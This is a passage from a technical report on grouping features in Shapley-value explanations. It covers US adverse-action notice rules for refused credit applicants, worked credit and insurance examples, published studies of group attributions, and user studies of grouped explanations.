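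A partition fixed early can still be a bad one, because someone who knows the model well may be able to guess which group would hide age without computing any scores. The bank should therefore also write down a reason for each group that doesn't depend on the results. Naudot and colleagues recommend grouping features only if they form a real unit of meaning or use, such as features that people would naturally interpret or remove together. "Financial maturity" would be hard to defend by that standard.

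A second safeguard is to give every protected characteristic its own score. Age would then keep its score of 0.5, whatever the credit history subtracts. All the race columns would share one score.

A separate score for age can still miss the problem if the model ignores age but uses the length of the credit history in its place, so an auditor also needs a joint score for age and the features that could stand in for it. The joint score can't replace the separate one, because opposite effects may cancel out when features are scored together. Subtracting one score from the other doesn't reliably isolate the effect of the stand-ins, because the two calculations group the features differently.

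Neither safeguard would have stopped the company in the census experiments, where age and race already had their own scores. Hwang and colleagues offer no technical defence but recommend that audits cover decisions about data preparation as well as the model. An auditor who had the original ages could rerun the explanation and find age ranked first again.

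## Groups and the reasons given to people refused credit

In the United States, whether a lender lists late payment on one line or three is also a legal question. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. It also requires a lender that takes an *adverse action*, such as refusing a loan or closing an account, to either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B implements the act and covers these notices in 12 CFR 1002.9. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the regulation and an official commentary on it.

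### What the rules require

The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under the regulation, which a post on the bankers' website BankersOnline quotes, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant scored too low on its scoring system.

The commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several points that bear on grouping:

- There is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
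- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. The lender must still give the reasons for the refusal.

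The CFPB went further in two circulars. In the press release for the first, CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. The second, from 2023, concerned the checklist of reasons on the CFPB's sample forms. In the official text, CFPB (2024) warned lenders not to tick the closest item if it isn't the actual reason, and not to give reasons so broad or vague that they obscure the actual ones. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender should name the type of shop or goods.

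The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements, so the act, the regulation and the commentary still apply. Regulation B itself also contains one of the 2023 examples, which says that a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but none of the three principal changes listed in a law firm's summary, Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), concerns refusal notices. A vague reason therefore still carries legal risk in late 2026, although lenders have less official guidance on what counts as vague.

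The nonprofit Better Markets criticised new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, for not addressing refusals without a clear reason, according to *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and to let them correct errors. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An applicant there could see all the late-payment columns even if the notice combines them into one reason.

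### From scores to a list of reasons

To turn a model's output into a list of reasons, a lender can take these steps:

1. Choose a reference, such as a typical accepted applicant.
2. Score each feature or group for its part in the difference between the applicant's output and the reference output.
3. Discard the scores that favour the applicant.
4. Rank the rest and keep the principal ones, normally no more than four.
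5. Attach a phrase to each, such as "late payment".

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for systems that give points for each factor, but it does not require any particular method. In both, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. That average can cover all applicants or only those whose total was at or just above the pass mark.

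On a scorecard, this shortfall is a Shapley value with the sign reversed. If the applicant gets s points for a factor and the comparison group averages m, the commentary's shortfall is m − s. The factor's marginal Shapley value is s − m, because the score is the sum of the points and the order in which features are added makes no difference.

The main reason given for a refusal can depend on which group the applicant is compared with. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for late payment and 10 for utilisation. Applicants who barely passed average 20 and 30, so the shortfalls are 10 and 20, and utilisation is the main reason. All applicants average 35 and 32, so the shortfalls are 25 and 22, and late payment is the main reason. This could easily happen if many of those who barely passed had also paid late.

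A lender using a scorecard can add the shortfalls from the three late-payment rows and rank the total as one factor, because the commentary doesn't limit a "factor" to a single column. Neural networks and tree ensembles don't give points for each factor, so lenders that use them have to rely on another sentence in the commentary. That sentence accepts any method with "substantially similar" results, but the commentary gives no test for similarity.

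### One applicant and four lists

Suppose a model adds up its inputs' contributions in log-odds. An applicant has made six late payments, three on a card and three on a loan. On each account, one payment was 30 to 59 days late, one was 60 to 89 days late and one was 90 or more days late. Compared with a reference applicant who always paid on time, each late payment adds 0.20, 0.25 or 0.30, depending on how late it was, and the six together add 1.50. High utilisation adds 0.38, recent inquiries 0.36, a short credit record 0.34 and a low income 0.32.

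The lender may store late payments in three columns, one for each range, or in six, with cards and loans separate. It could also group them as "late payment", or group them with inquiries and the length of the credit record as "credit history". The prediction is the same every time, but the four highest scores are different:

| Place | Three columns | Six columns | "Late payment" grouped | "Credit history" grouped |
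|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 or more days late, 0.60 | Utilisation, 0.38 | Late payment, 1.50 | Credit history, 2.20 |
| 2 | 60–89 days late, 0.50 | Inquiries, 0.36 | Utilisation, 0.38 | Utilisation, 0.38 |
| 3 | 30–59 days late, 0.40 | Short record, 0.34 | Inquiries, 0.36 | Low income, 0.32 |
| 4 | Utilisation, 0.38 | Low income, 0.32 | Short record, 0.34 | – |

With three columns, the applicant reads nearly the same reason three times, and inquiries drop off the list. With six, late payment disappears from the list, although it contributed about four times as much as utilisation. The lender could argue that it had not left out a principal factor, since none of the six columns scored above 0.30. But the applicant would wrongly believe that late payments were not a main reason for the refusal.

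Grouping everything as "credit history" keeps late payment on the list but hides it behind a vague label, like "financial profile" in the previous section. In a very similar example in the commentary, a lender that refuses an applicant because their credit history reveals delinquent credit obligations must give "delinquent credit obligations" as the reason. "Credit history" is only where the lender found the problem. The example doesn't settle how many columns a lender may combine, but it supports a reason about as broad as "late payment".

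Lenders also need to group features before the ranking in step 4. If a lender instead scored every column separately and merged repeated phrases at the end, the first list would shrink to late payment and utilisation, unless the lender then filled the two empty places. The second list would not change, because no late-payment column ranked high enough to be included.

### Separate and joint scores for two refused applicants

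Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo worked through this problem with a more realistic model. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, simulated 50,000 credit-card customers, some of whom defaulted within 18 months. They took the distribution of each of the ten features from credit bureau data, but simulated the correlations between features and the link to default. Nine of the features fall into four correlated sets:

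- balance (average card balance and total balance)
- utilisation (the shares of all accounts and of cards that are more than half used)
- late payment (two counts of accounts behind on payments, and the amount overdue)
- inquiries (all inquiries in 12 months and card inquiries in 24 months)

The tenth feature is credit age, the time since the customer's first credit product.

Nair and colleagues trained a neural network whose estimate of risk could not fall when late payments or inquiries increased, or rise when credit age increased. These constraints did not reduce accuracy on new data. The network scored 0.797, and an unconstrained one scored 0.787, on a measure of how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

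They then computed baseline Shapley values in log-odds, using as the baseline an invented applicant at the 75th percentile of each feature, with a 1.6% chance of default. They refused anyone whose chance of default was above 25%. They also considered other baselines, such as the nearest point at which the model would have accepted the applicant. That would show the smallest change needed for acceptance, but each applicant would have a different baseline, which a bank might struggle to explain.

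Nair and colleagues combine correlated features by treating each set as a single player. This gives the group Shapley value, although they don't use that name. They group the features because scoring them separately requires running the model on implausible mixtures of the two files, where its output is unreliable. They also suggest other ways to handle correlation, such as replacing the features with a smaller number of combined ones, but don't try them.

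One of the refused applicants had an 86% estimated chance of default, with four accounts in the first late-payment count and two in the second. Nair and colleagues report these scores:

| Characteristic | Each feature alone | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 1.85 (first count), 0.98 (second count), 1.71 (amount overdue) | 4.48 |
| Credit age | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Balance | 0.03, −0.20 | −0.33 |
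| Utilisation | 0.00, −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Inquiries | 0, 0 | 0 |

The four highest separate scores would include three versions of late payment, with credit age third. The late-payment reasons repeat one another more than the counts in Give Me Some Credit do, because the two counts here overlap. The first covers accounts at least 30 days late in the past year, and the second covers accounts late in the past six months. (The second count's name refers to 60 days late and its description to 30, but the counts overlap either way.) With joint scores, only late payment and credit age count against the applicant, so the notice needs just two reasons.

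Joint scoring also gives a better idea of what could reverse the decision. The 25% limit corresponds to log-odds of −1.10. This applicant's log-odds were 1.80, so they would have to fall by 2.90 for approval. None of the separate scores is that large, so an applicant who saw them might conclude that no single problem had caused the refusal. The joint score for late payment is 4.48, so a clean payment record would probably have been enough. This is only an estimate, because a Shapley value doesn't measure the effect of removing the late payments from the file.

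The method of combining scores mattered much less for this list. The three late-payment scores add up to 4.55, slightly more than the joint 4.48, and either figure would put late payment first. The difference was larger for balance, where the separate scores add up to −0.17 and the joint score is −0.33. The score for credit age also rose, from 1.57 to 1.79, although it was a single feature throughout. Nair and colleagues plotted two interactions in the network, one between the utilisation features and one between the balance features. Neither can explain these shifts, because an interaction within one set doesn't change any set's total. The network must also have learned interactions that involve at least three features from more than one set.

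The other refused applicant had a 29% chance of default and no late payments. Credit age scored 1.93 and inquiries over 12 months scored 1.01, but card inquiries over 24 months scored only 0.19, although the applicant had made four of them. Nair and colleagues suspect that the correlation between the two inquiry features may have caused this gap. Grouping them gave inquiries a score of 1.17 and left the order of the main reasons unchanged.

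Two applicants from one simulation are too few to show how often grouping changes a list of reasons. Nair and colleagues also built the data so that features with related meanings were strongly correlated. Grouping by meaning therefore gives the same sets as grouping by correlation, and the study can't help a lender whose data would give different sets under the two methods.

### A model with groups built in

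A lender can also group the features before training the model. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) does this with data from FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores. FICO released about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, which are loans secured on the borrower's house, for a 2018 competition on explaining models. The model has to predict from 23 features whether a borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half did.

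Grouping has a long history in this business. FICO groups the data behind its own scores into five categories. A person's payment record counts for 35% of the score and the amount they owe for 30%. The age of their credit record counts for 15%, while recent borrowing and the variety of credit types count for 10% each. Chen, Lin and colleagues used ten groups, which they call *subscales*, each with one to four features. The Delinquency subscale has four:

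- the percentage of accounts that were never delinquent
- the number of months since the most recent delinquency
- the worst delinquency in the last 12 months
- the worst delinquency ever

The model has two layers. The first contains a small logistic regression for each subscale, which uses only that subscale's features and produces its own probability of default, r. The second layer combines these probabilities:

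log-odds of default = b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀.

The weights α can't be negative, so a higher risk on any subscale never lowers the final risk. Each feature enters through a step function, which adds points when the feature passes certain thresholds. For features known to affect risk in one direction, such as the percentage of accounts never delinquent, the steps can only change the risk in that direction.

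Grouping the features did not reduce accuracy. The two-layer model was right for 73.8% of borrowers in the test data, compared with 73.6% for a version without subscales and 73.2% for XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, given the same steps as inputs. These differences are small compared with the variation between test samples, about two percentage points, so they are not evidence that grouping improves predictions.

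To explain a refusal, Chen, Lin and colleagues multiply each subscale's probability by its weight, take the two highest results, and list the two most important conditions within each. For one demonstration borrower with a 95.2% risk, Delinquency contributed 1.973 and the subscale for the age of accounts contributed 1.947. The list was:

1. Worst delinquency in the last 12 months coded 6 or less
2. At most 95% of accounts never delinquent
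3. Average age of accounts 48 months or less
4. Average age of accounts 69 months or less

The fourth reason adds nothing, because anyone who meets the third condition also meets the fourth. Each threshold of a step function gets its own points, so even a single feature can appear twice. The subscales ensured that delinquency appeared on the list, but the repetition returned when the method broke the subscales down again. Adding up each feature's points before ranking would have removed the repetition.

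Ranking subscales by α × r can also make a subscale the main reason for refusal when the applicant is only average on it. The subscales are trained to predict default, and about half of these borrowers defaulted, so an average borrower has an r of roughly 0.5 on every subscale. Suppose one subscale has a weight of 3 and another a weight of 2. An applicant with r = 0.5 on the first and r = 0.7 on the second gets scores of 1.5 and 1.4, so the first ranks higher. The commentary's second method measures r from the average, which would give scores of 0 and 0.4.

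### Grouping before or after training

The two-layer model solves several problems from earlier sections. Its log-odds are a sum of separate functions, one for each subscale. With a fixed baseline, a subscale's group Shapley value is therefore simply

α × (r for the applicant − r for the baseline).

The lender can compute a subscale's contribution without sampling or running the model on one person's late-payment records combined with other people's incomes. Adding up the Shapley values of the subscale's features gives the same total, and regrouping the other subscales doesn't change it. None of this is guaranteed for a neural network like the one Nair and colleagues used.

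However, the model can't learn interactions between subscales. For example, it can't learn that high utilisation raises the log-odds of default more for someone who has recently paid late. The model's accuracy suggests that such interactions add little in the FICO data, but they may matter in other data. A lender also has to retrain the model to change the groups, whereas it can regroup an explanation of a finished model at any time.

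*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, an earlier workshop paper by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), argues against adding explanations to a model after it has been built. Such explanations may not match the model's calculations. They can also be true but misleading, as when a lender refuses one person for "too many accounts open" and accepts another who has just as many. The first objection is strong, and a model with built-in groups largely avoids it. The second applies to any short list of reasons, including one from the two-layer model, because the accepted person may have had strengths that aren't on the list.

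They answer the second objection with a rule that holds for every past case. In one example from the 2021 paper, the model predicted a high risk for all 700 people with an external risk estimate of 63 or less and revolving balances of at least 73% of their limits. Such rules are easy to check, but Chen, Lin and colleagues stress that the rules describe patterns in the predictions and don't explain the model's calculations. The rule in this example doesn't mention delinquency, so if delinquency was a principal reason for refusing one of those people, the rule alone would not be an adequate notice.

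The external risk estimate also shows the limits of building groups into a model. It has its own subscale, but it combines several risk markers and presumably reflects late payments too. Part of an applicant's payment record may therefore count outside the Delinquency subscale, and "external risk estimate" would tell the applicant very little as a reason for refusal.

Built-in groups can also be too broad. When Chen, Lin and colleagues applied their method to the German Credit data, which covers only 1,000 applicants, they used just two subscales, one for credit and loan information and one for personal information, because using more tended to make the model overfit. Two groups may have been best for prediction, but "personal information" is too broad a reason for a lender to give someone it has refused. Chen, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the field has to choose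 the subscales by hand.

Nair and colleagues raise a different objection to models with steps. Two very similar applicants can get different decisions if they fall on either side of a threshold, which is hard to justify to the one who is refused. In the two-layer model, one extra month in the average age of accounts can lower the estimated risk by a whole step. But this objection does not apply to grouping itself, since a subscale could use smooth functions instead of steps.

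### What central-bank staff found

Cickovic and Serafino, of the Bank of England's model review division, tested how well common methods rank features. They describe the test in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the staff blog Bank Underground that gives their own views, not necessarily the Bank's. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and mildly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. The outcome in both was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

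The researchers trained four kinds of model on each dataset, from linear regression to a neural network, and ranked the features with four methods, including SHAP. They then compared the top ten features with the true order, which they knew from the weights they had used, and repeated this 500 times. With independent features, the agreement was close to 1, where 1 means an identical order. With correlated features, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs the agreement was negative. Features among the true top three often dropped far down the ranking, and unimportant ones moved up.

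These figures aren't error rates for refusal notices. Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, whereas a notice has to describe what the lender's model scored. If a model has learned to rely on a correlated stand-in for the true cause, an explanation that ranks the stand-in first describes the model correctly but counts as a mistake in the experiment. The rankings also show features' overall importance, not the reasons for individual refusals.

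Cickovic and Serafino suggest sorting features into groups that people can interpret, such as socioeconomic status, credit behaviour, stability and demographics, and reporting explanations for the groups. They didn't test whether this would improve the rankings, and they concede that defining the groups can become a research task in itself when there are many correlated features. Groups this broad might help someone at the bank review a model, but in a US refusal notice, "credit behaviour" would be as vague as "credit history".

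## Choosing and checking a grouping

Researchers in other fields often use groups at least as broad as "credit behaviour", and their published applications give some idea of what readers gain and lose from groups this broad.

### Groups in published applications

Jullum and colleagues grouped features by meaning to explain a random forest that predicts whether a driver will make an insurance claim. The data cover 10,302 customers, and Jullum and colleagues sorted the 23 features into three groups. Track Record covers past claims, points on the driving record, licence revocations and time as a customer. Car Information covers the car's value, age and type, and whether it is red. Personal Information has 13 features, including income, gender, children who drive and distance to work.

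Three scores can be enough to tell drivers apart. Track Record sharply raised the estimate for a man with ten points and a recently revoked licence. For a 60-year-old doctor with three recent claims, Track Record raised the estimate while Personal Information lowered it.

The Personal Information group is too broad to explain much. It raised the risk estimate most for a single mother of four who drives 27 miles to work, and Jullum and colleagues attribute this to her commute and her two driving children. Yet the same group lowered the estimate for another woman, who drives 42 miles. Her commute may have raised the estimate while other features, such as her PhD, lowered it by more, or her commute may have made no difference. We can't tell which from the group score, nor can we confirm the explanation for the single mother.

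In the bowel-disease example, only 6,965 of the 22,283 genes were in any of the 50 published gene sets. Jullum and colleagues trained a logistic regression with a lasso penalty on data from 100 people and explained its predictions for another 27. The model gave nonzero weights to 45 genes from 23 of the sets, so they scored those 23 sets. The scores for one set differed clearly between patients with Crohn's disease and those with ulcerative colitis, although the model was trained only to distinguish sick people from healthy ones.

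The set scores don't show which genes were responsible, and on average only about two genes per set had any weight. Jullum and colleagues also used the conditional value function, which gives a set credit for the information its genes carry about genes in other sets. A biologist following up on a high score would therefore also need the 45 weights.

Jullum and colleagues grouped features by time to explain a neural network's predictions of mortgage default. The network used a year of daily account balances from customers of Norway's largest bank, and they divided the year into quarters. In one example, simulated from real accounts, the balance swung widely in the first quarter and fell steadily in the last two. The last two quarters raised the estimated risk of default most, though a reader might have expected the swings to matter more.

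Grouping balances by quarter shows when the risk arose, but not whether a low, falling or erratic balance caused it. To treat a quarter as unknown, Jullum and colleagues replaced its balances with other customers' balances from the same quarter, adjusted so that the ends met the known balances on either side. If a balance fell steadily through the third quarter and the neighbouring quarters were known, the replacement would still contain most of the fall, so some of the credit for it would go to the neighbouring quarters.

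In *Group Shapley with Robust Significance Testing*, Wang, Chen and Giudici (2025) grouped features at two levels. Their model uses 98 features to predict how much of a defaulted bond's face value investors will recover. They sorted the features by economic meaning into 16 subgroups, and then into five groups for the bond, the firm, the industry, the market and the economy. The most important subgroup measured how close companies across the market were to default. The firm's share data ranked second and its medium-term probability of default ranked third. Both subgroups belong to the firm group, yet that group was one of the two least important of the five.

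Someone who saw only the five groups would conclude that the firm hardly mattered. The firm's subgroups may have pushed predictions in opposite directions and cancelled out, but the calculation could also be wrong. Wang and colleagues print a formula for a group's score whose weights don't add up to 1. If a model has only two features and both are in one group, the formula gives the group half instead of all of the output, and larger groups lose more. Wang and colleagues computed their scores with a separate algorithm for tree models, so it is unclear whether the error affected the results.

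They also count it as an advantage that grouping spreads importance more evenly, as measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when all scores are equal. The index falls from 0.70 for single features to 0.54 for the subgroups and 0.38 for the groups. But this drop isn't evidence that the groups are good, because putting all 98 features in one group would lower the index to 0.

In the hip-replacement study, Bosschieter and colleagues grouped features by where the data came from. They used patients' postcodes to look up facts about their neighbourhoods, mostly in census data, and called these features "community factors". This was the group with about eight times the importance of race. Some of that importance may reflect the patients' own poverty, even though the group's name suggests that the neighbourhood itself affects survival. The hospital data did not include patients' incomes, and Bosschieter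 and colleagues treat socioeconomic status as a reasonable proxy for them.

Their other medical study used 154 measurements of 521 young people to identify a symptom of depression. They sorted the measurements into nine groups, such as sleep, personality and brain networks. Life events and trauma formed the most important group, although only five of its features ranked among the top 20 individually. Bosschieter and colleagues also compared three ways of ranking nearly the same groups. Tests of abilities such as memory and reasoning ranked third, fifth or seventh depending on the method, so researchers who agree on the groups can still disagree about which matter most.

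### Dividing "Personal Information"

The single mother in the insurance example would learn more from narrower groups. The facts about her below come from Jullum and colleagues, but the model, all its numbers and her home in a city are invented. I assume nothing about her true scores.

The right groups depend on who is asking and why. Suppose the driver herself wants to know why her estimated risk is high and whether she can do anything about it. Before anyone looks at the scores, the insurer should list the characteristics she would recognise as separate reasons, and then assign each feature to one of them:

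| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Household | Children at home, driving children, single parent, marital status |
| Work and finances | Income, home value, education, job category, years in job |
| Where and how far she drives | City home, distance to work |
| Age | Age |
| Gender | Gender |

Some of these choices are debatable, and the number of driving children is the hardest to place. These children use the insured car, so the feature differs in meaning from the rest of the household group, and the family could change it by taking them off the policy. But the count of children at home presumably includes them, and an insurer could just as well record separate counts of children who drive and children who don't. The recoding test therefore puts both counts in one group. It also adds marital status and the single-parent column, because an insurer could work out who is a single parent from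 marital status and the number of children. The main partition keeps all four features together, and a rival partition separates driving children from the other three.

Distance to work and living in a city are easier to group because both describe how much traffic she meets, though they have different units and scoring them separately would also be reasonable. Home value might reflect her neighbourhood, but she would probably read it as a sign of wealth. Age and gender each get their own score because the law may restrict their use. Where the law also protects marital status, an auditor would need one score for marital status alone and another for it together with the single-parent column, which partly reveals it.

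Track Record and Car Information can stay as they are. Track Record resembles a car insurance group that Chen and colleagues suggest, which combines past accidents of differing seriousness. The three published lists name only 21 of the 23 features. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) puts leftover features in a residual group, and doing the same with the other two features here gives eight groups. The insurer should record both partitions, and the reasons for them, before computing any scores.

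### Scores at two levels

An exact calculation needs 256 sets with eight groups, compared with about 8.4 million with 23 single features. Suppose the baseline driver has log-odds of −1, or a 27% chance of a claim, and the single mother has log-odds of 1.6, or 83%. Most features add a fixed amount to the log-odds. The model also adds 0.6, but only if the driver is a single parent, has driving children and lives in a city.

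This 0.6 involves two groups, so household gets half and "where and how far she drives" gets the other half. The Owen value then divides household's half equally between the single-parent and driving-children features. The insurer can show the joint scores first and let the driver open each group to see the scores inside:

| Group | Joint score | Scores inside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 1.10 | Driving children 0.55, single parent 0.35, children at home 0.10, marital status 0.10 |
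| Where and how far she drives | 0.90 | City home 0.60, distance to work 0.30 |
| Track record | 0.30 | Points 0.20, past claims 0.10, others 0 |
| Car | 0.20 | Type of car 0.20, others 0 |
| Work and finances | 0.10 | Income 0.40, home value 0.10, years in job 0.10, job category −0.20, education −0.30 |
| Gender | 0.10 | – |
| Age | −0.10 | – |
| Leftover features | 0 | 0 each |

With the original three groups, she would have seen 2.10 for Personal Information, 0.30 for Track Record and 0.20 for Car Information. The narrower groups show that her household and driving conditions account for almost all of the 2.10. The second level also shows that her income added 0.40, which she could not have seen from the small total for work and finances. The scores at that level are a rough guide, because Owen values still depend on how the insurer encodes the columns within a group.

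To find out what would happen if her children stopped driving the car, the insurer has to change that feature and run the model again, because neither level shows this. Her log-odds would fall by 1.0, which is 0.4 for the driving children plus all of the 0.6 that depends on them. Her estimated chance of a claim would drop from 83% to 65%.

### When rival partitions disagree

The last step is to recompute the scores under the rival partition. The 0.6 now involves three groups, which get 0.2 each:

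| Group | Main partition | Rival partition |
|---|---|---|
| Driving children | In household | 0.60 |
| Household | 1.10 | 0.60 without driving children |
| Where and how far she drives | 0.90 | 0.80 |

All the other scores stay the same. The main reason changes from her household to where and how far she drives, mostly because the alternative grouping splits the household score in two. The interaction has a smaller effect, lowering the score for driving conditions by 0.10 and raising the combined score of the two household groups by the same amount.

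In a case like this, the insurer should report what holds under both partitions. Her household and her driving conditions each raised the estimate by much more than her track record or her car did. The insurer can name both without ranking them, and add that driving children raise the estimate more for a single parent in a city. If it must rank them, it should use the partition it recorded as the main one and mention that the order depends on the grouping.

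Sometimes two reasonable partitions have no useful conclusion in common. The insurer could then show the features individually and describe their interactions. This explanation would be longer, but a short one would falsely suggest that the prediction had one clear main reason.

### When to leave features single

A model with five or six features that describe different things doesn't need groups, because a reader can take in the whole list and grouping would only remove detail. But the number of features isn't enough to decide whether to group them. The example of the refused borrower at the start of this report had only six features, but three of them described late payment.

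Features should also be scored separately if people would act on them differently. An applicant can pay down a card balance but can only wait for a credit record to get longer, so a joint score for the two would not help much in deciding what to do. If the features also describe one characteristic, as driving children and children at home arguably do, a reasonable compromise is to give a group score as well as the individual scores.

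Protected attributes should stay ungrouped for the reasons given earlier. Jullum and colleagues also suggest leaving any feature of special interest ungrouped and grouping the rest. They say their method isn't suitable if neither knowledge of the features nor the dependence between them suggests sensible groups.

### What studies with users have found

No published experiment seems to test whether people understand grouped attributions better than separate ones. A direct test would randomly split people into two sets and explain the same predictions to both, showing one set grouped attributions and the other separate ones. It would then ask everyone which characteristic most affected the prediction, or how the prediction would change if a feature changed.

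The closest experiment concerns rules instead of scores. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, taught people to classify invented kinds of flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new ones without help. Some read full explanations, while others read versions that clustered details, removed irrelevant ones or did both. For example, participants might read that a flower grows in "water or mud" in a clustered explanation, but only in water in the full one.

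People who saw clustered details classified more specimens correctly than those who saw full explanations (p = 0.009, or 0.016 when the explanation also left out irrelevant details). They were no more confident and did not rate the explanations as more useful. Clustering alone did not make them significantly faster, but clustering and leaving out irrelevant details together did.

This is weak evidence for grouping attributions. "Water or mud" tells a reader that mud would also satisfy the rule, which the full explanation of a flower growing in water does not, and this extra information could explain the improvement. A joint score for late payment contains less information than three separate scores, so it might not help in the same way. The sample was also small, with only 19 people in each of the full and clustered groups. Saribatur and colleagues report 99 participants, but their group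 sizes add up to 97. Neither accuracy result has a p-value below 0.0083, the threshold under a strict correction for comparing all six pairs of groups.

Naming a group can also slow people down. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people rules about the food or medicine that would suit imaginary aliens. Some rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time, while others named it once and then used the name. People took about 8 seconds longer with named combinations in the food version and 13 seconds longer in the medical version. The names had no significant effect on accuracy, but participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty may have shown up mainly as extra time.

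These names were new to everyone, whereas most borrowers already know what "late payment" means. A label such as "financial maturity" is probably a greater burden, because a reader would have to look it up or guess its meaning. This is another reason to choose groups that people already recognise.

Studies of preferences are more favourable to grouping. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) showed five prototype displays to 21 doctors and nurses who worked in children's intensive care. The displays explained a model that used 146 features to predict deaths in hospital. All the participants preferred displays that took less effort to read, for example by combining all the features based on blood pressure. They also wanted to open a group and see its individual features, so the final design had two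 levels. Nurses tended to prefer simpler, fixed displays, while doctors wanted more control.

In a smaller study, *VBridge* (2021), all four clinicians liked a display that arranged features in a hierarchy because it spared them unnecessary detail. *VBridge* also notes that no standard exists for designing such a hierarchy. In *Explainable recommendation*, six participants combined related features themselves, and participants suggested letting users create their own groups. A doctor could then group all of a patient's smoking history, but the software would have to recompute the joint scores for each new grouping. Users could also try different groups until they found an explanation they liked.

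People may prefer grouped displays without understanding them better. Clinicians showed a similar preference for brevity in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), where 30 of 39 chose a list of the few most important features over a full list. The study did not test grouping, but dividing a characteristic into separate features does the most harm in short lists, because all of its parts can fall below the cut-off.

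How people use the scores also matters. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for non-experts, participants found attributions easy to understand, but some assumed that the scores showed causes or that the features were independent. They were also inclined to act on the features with the highest scores. A driver who sees "household" at the top of the list may try to change something about her household, even if only one feature in the group had much effect on the estimate.
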